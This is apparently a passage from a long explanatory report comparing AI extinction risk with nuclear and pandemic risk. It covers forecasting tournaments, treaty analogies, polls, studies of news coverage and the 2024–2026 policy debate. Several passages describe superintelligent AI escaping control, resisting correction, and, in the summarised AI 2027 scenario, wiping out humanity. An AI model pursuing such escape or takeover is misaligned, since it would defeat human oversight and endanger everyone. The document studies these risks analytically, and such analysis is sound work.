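The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill almost everyone. Dividing their extinction estimates by their catastrophe estimates gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction, about 18 percent for AI and 2 percent for nuclear weapons.

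Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The superforecasters also considered nuclear weapons the more likely cause of a catastrophe, but not of extinction. The comparison therefore depends on what "doom" means, and Axios points out that some people use the word for extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. There is also little agreement about how likely doom is, and the same article quotes the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99 percent.

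The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group persuaded the other much during four months of argument, although participants had an incentive to share their best arguments.

There are reasons to be wary of both groups. AI specialists judged AI and biology specialists judged pathogens, so the experts' rows compare different people, and only seven of the biology specialists answered the final survey. When the Forecasting Research Institute pooled all its experts, pathogens came last. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that takes extinction unusually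 seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The superforecasters had earned their records mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics. Those who were best at guessing other participants' forecasts also gave lower risks, but they may have known each other well.

The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had done about equally well, and that both had underestimated AI progress. Their AI figures are therefore probably out of date. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent,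 and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 percent. Anyone who expects such AI much sooner than they did in 2022 should also raise their estimate, unless they have become more confident that people can control it.

The wording of a question can matter even more. When the institute surveyed the public, people who gave the chance of extinction as odds (such as 1 in 10,000) gave estimates about a million times lower than people who gave it as a percentage. Wording presumably affects professional forecasters less, but the difference between 0.38 and 0.5 percent still deserves little weight. A ranking of dangers may be more reliable, because participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and disease, and such general pessimism would affect all three.

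### AI's rank at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent

This comparison uses superforecasters' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from nuclear weapons (4 percent) and pathogens (1.8 percent), along with three assumed probabilities that AI kills everyone by 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity, or 800 million of the eight billion people alive. Multiplying by the probabilities gives at least 32 million expected deaths from nuclear weapons and 14 million from pathogens.

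| Chance that AI kills everyone | AI's rank by probability | Expected deaths from AI | AI's rank by expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Third | 8 million | Third |
| 1% | Third | 80 million | First |
| 10% | First | 800 million | First |

At 1 percent, AI's rank depends on whether one counts disasters or deaths. Its rank by deaths could easily change, because the comparison uses 800 million deaths, the smallest toll that counts as a catastrophe. If a typical nuclear catastrophe killed three tenths of humanity, the expected deaths from nuclear war would be 96 million and AI would fall to second place.

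AI ranks higher on the superforecasters' figures when only extinction is counted, and would come first even if its probability were 0.1 percent. On the experts' figures, AI would rank third if its probability were 0.1 percent, just behind pathogens if it were 1 percent, and first if it were 10 percent. People who agree on the risk from AI may therefore rank it differently because they disagree about the risk from pathogens.

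### No record to count from

Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that pandemics and nuclear war are "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". Plagues have repeatedly killed millions of people, and two atomic bombs destroyed two cities in 1945, but there has never been an AI takeover.

However, a historical record helps less than it seems to. Teams in the tournament mostly used history to estimate the yearly chance of a pathogen killing more than 1 percent of humanity within five years, and put it at 0.3 to 0.35 percent. Over the 78 years to 2100, that adds up to between 20 and 24 percent. But for natural pathogens the superforecasters gave a final estimate of 3.63 percent and the biology experts 8.14 percent, mainly because they thought medicine had improved. Williams reports that they also disagreed about which centuries to count. These judgements lowered the estimate by well over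 half. There is no record at all of two nuclear-armed states using their full arsenals in a war, or of human extinction from any cause.

Estimates of the risk from nuclear war and pandemics are less reliable than they look, but estimates of the risk from AI are less reliable still. We know that viruses spread and warheads explode, so the main uncertainty is how bad things would get. With AI, people still disagree about whether a superintelligent system can exist and whether it would resist correction. That disagreement is a reason for a wider range of estimates, which can include high numbers as well as low ones.

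### Priority

How much a government should spend on each danger also depends on what the money would achieve. The tournament's organisers asked participants to divide among the risks an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share on every question, except that in their final answers the superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk.

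Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded, given what others were already spending. Someone can think nuclear war is the bigger problem overall and still give the next $10,000 to AI, because thousands of diplomats, officers and inspectors already work on nuclear weapons. This supports treating AI as a priority, even for people who put the chance of extinction below half a percent, but it does not support equal budgets.

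American law groups AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in 2022, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at RAND assessed six threats for the government, including these three. The British public was less sure that AI belonged with the other two. In early 2022, YouGov found that 84 percent of Britons wanted the government to have contingency plans for a pandemic, 79 percent for nuclear war and 43 percent for robots or AI. The AI figure was also well below the 72 percent who wanted a plan in case the bees died out, though it had risen from 27 percent in 2016.

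Unlike pandemics and nuclear war, AI is also a product that people want. Vermeer used this point to argue against shutting down AI development, saying that people care a great deal about the benefits and should not have to give them up to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe".

One reply is that instead of nuclear weapons and pandemics, the comparison should be with nuclear power and virus research, which are useful and which governments license and inspect. Another is that people want better medicines and software, which might not require a superintelligence. But nobody can say where useful AI ends and superintelligence begins, and companies use much the same methods to pursue both, which weakens this second reply. The benefits mean that being cautious requires giving up more, but they don't change how dangerous the technology is.

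The three dangers also overlap, because AI could cause the other two. Participants in the tournament listed biological and nuclear weapons among the ways AI might kill people. In a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert in biology or biosecurity put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models gained certain abilities. War seems less likely. RAND researchers described six ways AI could start a major war but argued that it probably would not start one.

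If a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus, a forecaster could count the deaths under pandemics, under AI or under both. Williams suggests that some experts who gave high totals for disease may have been thinking of a pathogen released by an AI. Readers can't tell from separate rankings how much the two risks overlap.

Sceptics can use the overlap to argue for defending against pandemics and nuclear weapons and leaving AI alone. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the strongest greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics, along with research on AI safety. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) also includes biological surveillance among the things the American government needs in order to prepare for advanced AI. These measures would be worth having even if AI turned out to be harmless. But they protect people only against methods that somebody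 has foreseen, which was the Existential Risk Observatory's complaint about RAND's three routes.

### Treaties and inspections

Hendrycks said in the press release that the world "has successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war", and that AI needed the same level of effort. A bill by the American legislators Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar reportedly models its penalties on nuclear weapons law. How well nuclear-style rules could work for AI depends a good deal on what inspectors can find and count.

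| | Fissile material | Pathogens | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it comes from | Enrichment plants and reactors | Nature, laboratory freezers, synthetic DNA | A handful of advanced factories |
| Can someone copy it cheaply? | No | Yes, from a tiny sample | Chips no, trained models yes |
| Peaceful uses | Electricity, medicine | Vaccines, research | Almost any heavy computing |
| International agreement | Treaty of 1968, with inspectors | Convention of 1972, without inspectors | No treaty, though some countries restrict exports |

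The Non-Proliferation Treaty works as well as it does because fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, is hard to make and easy to measure. Under the treaty, countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them, and the others promised not to build any and to let inspectors check their nuclear sites. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty.

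The treaty deserves only part of the credit, since American security guarantees also persuaded some allies that they didn't need their own bombs. The treaty has also had failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined but later withdrew, then tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme despite inspections, until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme. The countries that kept their nuclear weapons promised to negotiate on disarmament, but they still have thousands of those weapons.

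The Biological Weapons Convention went further by banning a whole class of weapons, but it gave nobody the power to inspect. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and for years the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Inspections would have been difficult anyway, because the tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons.

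The tournament's forecasters did not expect the ban to hold. The median superforecaster predicted that experts would believe seven countries had biological weapons programmes by 2050, and the median biology expert predicted 10.5. Still, nobody has yet used such a weapon to kill 100,000 people. Many forecasters explained this by saying that germs are hard to aim and states have better weapons, reasons that have little to do with the convention. Bans are easiest to keep when there is little demand for what they prohibit, so this one is a poor precedent for AI.

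The chips that train the most capable AI systems are in some ways as easy to track as uranium. A few companies design them, one Taiwanese company makes most of the best ones, and a single Dutch company sells the machines needed to print them. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so they are hard to hide. But an inspector who counts 100,000 chips in a building learns only how much computing the building can do. To find out whether the chips are training a superintelligence or forecasting the weather, the inspector would need to check what they are computing, which the owner will want to keep secret.

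A trained model is much more like a germ than like uranium, because it can be copied. A thief could put the file on ordinary disks and run it somewhere else. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a computing limit that covers every dangerous system this year may miss some a few years later. No similar trend has reduced the uranium needed for a bomb to a tiny amount.

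The consequences of failure may also differ. Five countries, counting South Africa, have built nuclear weapons outside the treaty's rules, and the world has so far survived, partly because other countries could threaten to strike back. If the last step of MIRI's argument is right, a single superintelligence that escaped control could cause disaster, so a treaty with the same record as the nuclear one would not be enough. The nuclear precedent is more encouraging if AI improves slowly and the first systems to escape control are weak, because governments could then learn from their mistakes, as nuclear inspectors did after Iraq when they demanded wider access to sites and information.

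### How the public ranks them

Most people rank AI below both pandemics and nuclear war. The following three polls used different questions, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Poll | What people did | Nuclear weapons or war | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, United States, April 2023 | Said whether each of nine possible causes of extinction concerned them | 66% | 53% | 46% |
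| YouGov, United States, August 2025 | Picked up to three likely causes from a list | 55% | 26% | 16% |
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, summer 2024 | Named three likely causes without a list | 42% | 37% | 9% |

AI ranked fifth of the nine causes in 2023, also behind world war and climate change. YouGov noted that 46 percent of people were concerned about AI ending the human race, though only 43 percent had said earlier in the same poll that they were concerned about the human race ending at all. Naming a cause probably raised the figure, as it may have in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

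AI ranked fifth again in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this time behind a meteor. Republicans chose it more often than Democrats, by 18 to 12 percent, but the difference may have little to do with their views of AI. Democrats were far more likely to use one of their three choices on climate change, by 56 to 12 percent, which left them only two for other answers.

To avoid suggesting causes, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, gave 1,452 British adults three blank spaces to fill in. Nine percent named AI, about half the share YouGov found in Britain when AI was on a list, although the figures for climate change and pandemics were both higher without a list. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until somebody mentions it, and then find it plausible, or that they may think of it but not say so for fear of looking silly.

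## What studies of news coverage have found

If few people think of AI as a cause of extinction until somebody mentions it, it matters how often the news mentions it. Researchers measure this with content analysis, sorting a sample of texts into defined categories and counting them. Their samples run from the 1980s to October 2024, and in all of them extinction and loss of control are a small share of AI news. But AI news grew so much after ChatGPT that even a small share meant many stories.

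### Before ChatGPT

The longest study tracked keywords and tone in 30 years of *The New York Times*. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel, published it in 2017. According to a summary by Anthis and colleagues, it found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits such as better health care. Coverage increased sharply from 2009 and was optimistic on the whole. Hope and fear can grow together, because anyone who comes to think AI is powerful has reason to expect both more good and more harm from it. The study covers only one newspaper, which is not typical of the press.

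Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, sampled 399 articles published between January 2009 and September 2018 in five newspapers: *USA Today*, *The New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Post* and *The Washington Post*. Three graduate students coded the articles. Benefits came up in 52.9 percent of them and risks in 47.6 percent. Business was the main topic in 143 articles, threats in 34 and science fiction in 15.

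The coders also rated how specific each article was about the risks it mentioned. Articles scored fairly high on misuse, lost jobs and invasions of privacy, but low on threats to human existence and AI as a "runaway train". A reader could learn from these articles how a company might misuse personal data, but probably not how a machine might come to threaten anybody, and would have had to get that from another source, such as a film.

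For their report *An Industry-Led Debate*, researchers at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism examined AI coverage in six British news outlets over eight months of 2018. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about the industry's products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about economics and national security, and left-leaning ones more about discrimination and privacy. In a later paper, the same researchers argued that British news led readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a set of technologies that could solve almost any problem. If they are right, readers saw something like superintelligence presented as a product in the business pages well before they saw it presented as a danger.

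*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) is the most detailed study of coverage just before ChatGPT. It examines 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022 that had AI as a central topic, 100 of them from *The Wall Street Journal*, 60 from *The New York Times* and 48 from *The Washington Post*. Ninety percent focused on the present, usually on a product already in use. Benefits outweighed costs in 46 percent of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37 percent. The most common complaint, found in 53 percent of the articles, was that AI didn't work very well.

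Only a few of the 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned massive job losses. The words "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly AI that can do most things a person can) hardly appeared, and usually when someone was criticising the ideas as unrealistic. One writer in *The Washington Post* suggested that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern", but Vicsek and colleagues found such passages rare even there. In the year to June 2022, the newspapers mostly treated AI as an everyday technology with costs and benefits in the present. Most of their articles neither made grand promises about AI nor dwelt on earlier promises that had not been met. This may help to explain why the warnings of 2023 seemed sudden, although researchers had been making them for years.

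### Terminator pictures

For years, newspapers illustrated stories about the dangers of AI with a red-eyed metal skeleton or some other armed robot. People on opposing sides of the debate dislike these pictures. The Future of Life Institute, which worries that AI could cause human extinction, complained that articles reporting Stephen Hawking's warnings typically came with an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. It objected that such pictures suggest the danger comes from the robot's body, when a system with the wrong goal might need only an internet connection to do harm.

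Better Images of AI, a non-profit project that began offering free alternative pictures in 2021, objects to pictures from science fiction for a different reason, arguing that they make it harder to understand how AI already affects people. A picture of a robot leaves out the programmers, the managers who bought the software, and anyone whose benefits it stopped. The project also discourages pictures of glowing blue brains and of robot hands reaching out to human ones, which are cheerful but equally uninformative.

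Editors have few good alternatives to pictures of the Terminator. A photograph of a data centre is accurate but looks like a warehouse, and there is no real event to photograph for a story about losing control of AI. An image from the film quickly shows readers that the story is about dangerous machines, but it also encourages them to take the story less seriously. Even an article that set out all five steps of MIRI's argument could look like a piece about a film.

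The studies in this section all counted words, so none of them measured how common such pictures are. Science fiction seems to have been less prominent in the text than the pictures would suggest. It was the main topic of about 4 percent of the articles in Chuan and colleagues' sample, and three researchers who studied German coverage in 2022 titled their report *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*.

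### The first months of ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release with coverage in the six months after. The researchers collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites that were free to read, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. They then used software to label the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

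The labels were "semantic frames", a term from linguistics for standard situations with roles for people and things. These are different from Entman's frames. The sentence "Doctors warned patients about the chatbot" contains the frame "warning", with doctors as the speaker and the chatbot as the topic. The software could therefore find sentences about danger even if they did not use the word "danger", and identify who was warning whom.

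The researchers then took 200 sentences about danger from each period. Two of the researchers separately judged whether AI was the source of the danger, a protection against it, or neither.

| Measure | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles a month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with at least one danger-related frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger sentences with AI as the source, first coder | 35% | 64% |
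| Danger sentences with AI as the source, second coder | 31% | 67.5% |
| Articles that mention AGI | 15 (about 1.9%) | 100 (about 1.9%) |

The two-thirds figure comes from 400 sentences that were all about danger of some kind, so it doesn't measure how much AI news is about danger. More than half of the later articles contained no danger-related frame at all. What changed after ChatGPT was what the sentences presented as dangerous. A typical earlier sentence might have described software that helps a bank catch thieves, while a later one might have described thieves using the software.

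Ryazanov and colleagues attributed this first to worries about particular uses, such as fraud, abuse and cheating in exams. But the share of sentences about very broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one coder's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's. That accounts for about half of the total increase on the first count and about two fifths on the second. Some of these sentences may have been about extinction, but a phrase like "the dangers of AI" doesn't specify which dangers are meant.

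The share of AI articles that mentioned AGI did not change, which surprised the researchers, but the number rose from 15 to 100. People who read the news in general were therefore much more likely to come across AGI than before, which probably explains why so many remember 2023 as the year when the press discovered superintelligence. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the CAIS statement, so it includes coverage of the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google but almost none of the coverage that followed the statement.

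### The feeling that nobody can stop it

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied a longer run of coverage, from June 2020 to September 2023, in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found fascination with ChatGPT but also considerable tension and doubt, and they rejected the idea that journalists had systematically hyped AI. All three newspapers often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. The attitude they shared most was "open-ended technological inevitability", the researchers' term for the belief that AI will change everything, though nobody knows how and nobody can prevent it.

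Magalhães thinks this attitude has served the interests of the big technology companies. In Entman's terms, a story that treats powerful AI as inevitable rules out the remedy of not building it. The remaining remedies are all ways of adapting, such as retraining workers or writing safety rules. Its readers would tend to find a ban on superintelligence naive, even if the journalist never mentioned one.

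Journalists could answer that they were describing what was happening, since no leading laboratory paused when 30,000 people asked. Magalhães concedes that the companies have the power to push AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid, but says that newspapers could have given more space to people who want to resist. Some newspapers also compared AI with nuclear weapons, which fits badly with implying that AI is inevitable, because governments managed to limit the spread of those weapons.

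A summary from the University of Massachusetts Amherst describes an article in the journal *Digital Journalism* that divides hype about AI into five types. One type concerns how journalists and news organisations present AI to the public, which sometimes reinforces a belief in innovation and inevitability. This is the researchers' interpretation, not a count of articles.

### Sweden's opinion pages

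Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, studied opinion pieces instead of news reports. They searched the Swedish press from 2000 to October 2023, found 318 pieces that mentioned AI, and kept the 74 that were really about AI. Eleven made an argument about "long-term" risk, 31 about "short-term" risk, and 32 made no argument about risk.

The study defined a short-term risk as a concrete problem "here and now", and a long-term risk as a hypothetical scenario or a threat to humanity's existence. One of the eleven long-term pieces accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette and argued that systems like ChatGPT were only a small step from AGI, so its author was clearly worried about the near future. The count is a fair measure of how often Swedish writers argued about extinction or something similarly hypothetical, but it does not measure how soon they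 expected it.

Who wrote the pieces is perhaps more interesting. Politicians and campaign organisations wrote none of the eleven, and none came from a computer scientist at a university, although computer scientists wrote more often than academics from any other discipline. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists wrote most of them, and a single mathematician wrote four. In a country of ten million people, one persistent professor can supply more than a third of the argument about existential risk. (The researchers were not entirely outside the debate themselves. One had co-written a piece in the sample whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", and left the coding of it to a colleague.)

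### Existential risk in 27 countries

The best single figure for news coverage of existential risk comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. There were too many for people to read, so they used the language model GPT-4o to pick out the articles that reported negative effects of AI, then summarise and categorise each effect. The model found 47,731 negative effects in 16,312 articles.

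| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

An article counted as existential if it reported any such risk, even in one paragraph near the end. The category was also broad, covering loss of control that leads to war as well as human extinction. Existential risk was therefore the main subject of fewer than 7.2 percent of these articles, possibly far fewer. The 7.2 percent is also a share of only the articles in which the model detected some harm. Of all 42,853 articles, a little under 3 percent mentioned existential risk at all.

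When the researchers checked the model against 1,060 effects that people had labelled, it put about 15 percent of them in a plainly wrong category. The researchers kept only the categories in which it had found at least 70 percent of the examples that people had found. If it missed 30 percent of the existential articles and wrongly included no others, their true share would be about 10 percent instead of 7.2, which would not change the ranking by much.

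Outlets on the right reported existential risk somewhat more often than outlets on the left (9.1 versus 6.8 percent). The figure was 23.1 percent for right-wing outlets in Australia and the rest of Oceania, but the sample had very few articles from them, and three articles out of 13 would give that percentage.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, compared what American outlets of different politics wrote in 7,893 articles from the same period. One of their categories covered failures and limitations of AI systems. In this category, left-wing outlets wrote about weak and unreliable systems, such as a chatbot with no moral compass and crude guardrails, while right-wing outlets wrote about AI that could "annihilate" humankind or take control of civilisation. These are examples the researchers chose, so they do not show how common either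 kind of story was. They do show that two people can read equal amounts about "AI safety" and come away with opposite ideas of the problem, because one reads about AI that works badly and the other about AI that may become too capable to control.

Coverage of misuse also split along partisan lines. Right-wing outlets worried that the government would use AI to push left-wing ideas, while left-wing outlets worried that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories. Extinction had not yet become a partisan issue in this way, but these existing divisions could make it one.

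Anthis and colleagues analysed a still larger collection of 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They used software that groups words with similar meanings into topics. One Twitter topic, which they labelled "existential risk", included "take over", "singularity" and "wipe out". The closest newspaper topic they list is about campaigns and includes "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons". In general, newspapers focused more on the components of AI systems, such as smart speakers, and Twitter posts more on social issues. This fits the other evidence that extinction was a minor subject in print, and suggests that people who followed the argument on social media saw a rather different debate.

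Their 57 interviews with AI professionals help to explain how warnings get lost. One interviewee, whom they call Sergio, said words like "catastrophic" were so alarming that "I switch off completely". The researchers also point out that a warning can lose its call for action as it spreads. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" becomes "superintelligence is coming", which investors may hear as good news. Their example is Sam Altman, who has credited Yudkowsky, a prominent voice warning against superintelligence, with an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. They did not measure how often this happens.

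### Does the press spread doom or hype?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argues that journalists have given a small group of people who expect AI to kill everyone far more attention than their arguments deserve. In 2018, the Reuters Institute made nearly the opposite complaint, that the press repeats the industry's claims about how useful AI will be.

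The counts do not support Weiss-Blatt's complaint very well as a description of ordinary coverage. Existential risk came up in about one in fourteen of the articles that reported any harm from AI, and Allaham and colleagues conclude from their study of 27 countries that the press was more concerned with present, tangible risks. Her complaint would be better supported if she meant the total number of stories, which grew enormously, or the most prominent ones. A content analysis counts Yudkowsky's article in *Time* the same as a paragraph about chatbots on a local news site, but his article prompted a question at the White House.

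It is also unclear how much coverage would be right, because surveys of AI researchers point both ways. Very few researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, which might suggest the press exaggerates the risk. But more than a third of those in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a one in ten chance, and a risk that large would usually deserve more than a mention in 7 percent of the bad news. Whether someone thinks the press exaggerates therefore depends mostly on what they already believe about the risk.

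The complaint about industry is better supported, at least as it applies to sources. People from companies appeared in 64.7 percent of the American articles that Chuan and colleagues coded, and scientists in 29.1 percent. In the three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied, 155 of the 208 articles cited someone from a company and eight cited an activist. Of the articles in which everyone cited had a stake in the product under discussion, 71 percent stressed benefits, compared with 12 percent of those in which nobody cited had a stake.

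That is a very large gap, but the quotations may not have caused it. A reporter covering the launch of a medical program will call the company and write something fairly positive, while one investigating a wrongful arrest will call a lawyer. In both cases the subject determines the sources and the tone. About a fifth of the articles that cited only interested parties still presented costs as outweighing benefits, usually because the reporter had added criticism. Very little of the language was hype in the usual sense. Grand promises tended to appear in a sentence or two from somebody in the industry, and several articles were mainly about how AI had failed to live up to such promises. The *Wall Street Journal*, the most favourable of the three papers, ran some of the sharpest attacks on hype.

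Coverage elsewhere may be tamer. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a Canadian study arguing that the country's mainstream press avoided controversies about AI because it treated the Canadian AI industry as a national project. Hinton and Bengio did much of their work in Canada, so its newspapers had unusually good access to people who could have explained the risks.

The two complaints can apply to the same story. After the CAIS statement, some of the people warning of extinction were the heads of the companies building the technology. A story quoting Altman on the end of the world therefore contains both the doom that Weiss-Blatt criticizes and the reliance on industry sources that the Reuters Institute criticizes. Ryazanov and colleagues found that after ChatGPT a larger share of sentences quoted somebody or mentioned people in positions of leadership, and they suspect that the dominance of industry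 voices got worse. Separate counts of risks and sources would miss this overlap, so researchers also need to check who is voicing which risk.

### What the counts miss

Headlines can mislead, as the *New York Times* headline about the 2009 AAAI panel did. Many people read only the headline, which an editor usually writes instead of the reporter. The large studies analyze headlines and text together or only the text, while a British study of 671 items about ChatGPT from early 2023 analyzed only the headlines. None of these studies can show whether headlines are more frightening than the stories, because that would require coding the two separately and comparing them.

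A study's categories also limit what it can find. Dennis Nguyen, one of Vicsek's co-authors, found that 47 percent of articles mainly about AI and data in the 2010s and early 2020s explicitly discussed risks. His four types of risk were cybercrime and cyberwar, false information, surveillance, and biased data, none of which would cover a story about losing control of a superintelligence.

Comparisons over time are hard to make reliably because the studies of different periods used different kinds of news outlet. Most of the evidence from before ChatGPT comes from papers like *The New York Times*, but most of the later evidence comes from free websites because the researchers' software could not get past paywalls. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had identified in their 27-country study. If free sites cover danger differently from paywalled papers,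 some of the apparent change since 2022 may come from the change in sources.

These studies leave out television, podcasts and online video altogether. This is a serious gap, since the Reuters Institute reported in 2025 that more Americans were getting news from social media and video platforms than from news websites. A two-hour interview with Yudkowsky on a popular podcast contains far more of the argument than any newspaper article and may reach more people, while a ten-second clip from it contains hardly any of the argument. Counts of newspaper sentences don't show how often people see either the interview or the clip.

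A few people also have a large influence on what the rest of the press says. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an Oxford study of 30 years of American and British coverage, in which the ten most-cited AI scholars received 70 percent of the media attention given to such experts. They also cite a study of 3,098 articles from four outlets, more than 200 of them written by one reporter, Cade Metz. Hinton also told Metz why he had left Google. Coverage can change quickly if a few scholars and reporters change their minds, and a study that averages coverage over several years will obscure such changes.

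The newest articles in any of these samples date from October 2024, before researchers inside AI companies began to warn the public about superintelligence in September 2026. The 7.2 percent figure is therefore not a reliable description of the press today.

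## 2024 to 2026: the argument over how soon superintelligence could come

In the year and a half after the Bletchley summit, governments lost much of their interest in AI catastrophe, while AI companies began to say they meant to build superintelligence. When the argument picked up again in 2025, a few sceptics still doubted that superintelligence was possible, but most people were now arguing about whether it might come by 2030, take several decades, or arrive so gradually that nobody could name the year.

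### The retreat

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep a way to shut the models down, and face lawsuits over catastrophes they had failed to guard against. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it, while OpenAI, Google, Meta, Ng and LeCun opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. His objection is fair for harms like those from faulty hospital software, but weaker for loss of control, which people fear mainly from the most capable systems, and in 2024 those were also the most expensive.

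President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next month the successor to the Bletchley summit, called the AI Action Summit, met in Paris. Vice-President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, and within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

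None of this followed from new evidence that the danger was small. Vance talked about jobs, hostile governments and foreign rules that burdened American companies. In May he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read a new forecast with an ending in which AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

### AI 2027

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, published the forecast *AI 2027* with the well-known blogger Scott Alexander and other colleagues. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over the company's programming and then most of its research during 2027, so that years of progress take months. By the end of that year OpenBrain has a superintelligence. In one ending, the company keeps racing against a Chinese rival and the AIs wipe out humanity with biological weapons. In the other, it slows down in time, and a small committee ends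 up with enormous power.

The AI Futures Project's forecast puts dates on Good's intelligence explosion. The group based them on extrapolated trends, the experience of people who had worked at OpenAI, and what it describes as more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants.

*AI 2027* can be criticised as a forecast written as fiction. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that Alexander rewrote their material to make it engaging, and that "the fun parts" are his. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland defended the story's level of detail. He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is still useful to work out specific hypotheses in detail, even unlikely ones. He added that the story's timeline had roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Lifland's own median for AI that outperforms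 the best human programmers was 2030, about three years later than in the story, so the title did not represent the whole team's prediction.

The detail does have the advantage that other people can check it. Kokotajlo had made a similar forecast in a 2021 essay on what 2026 would look like. Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor reject *AI 2027*, but they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the 2021 essay's technical predictions had proved "eerily accurate" and its social ones mostly wrong. Kokotajlo agreed with their assessment.

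Events also seem to be moving more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague estimated that they were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted speed. The least accurate prediction was that public attention to AI would grow, since it had not grown in the survey they had chosen to measure it. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects into one, which had not happened.

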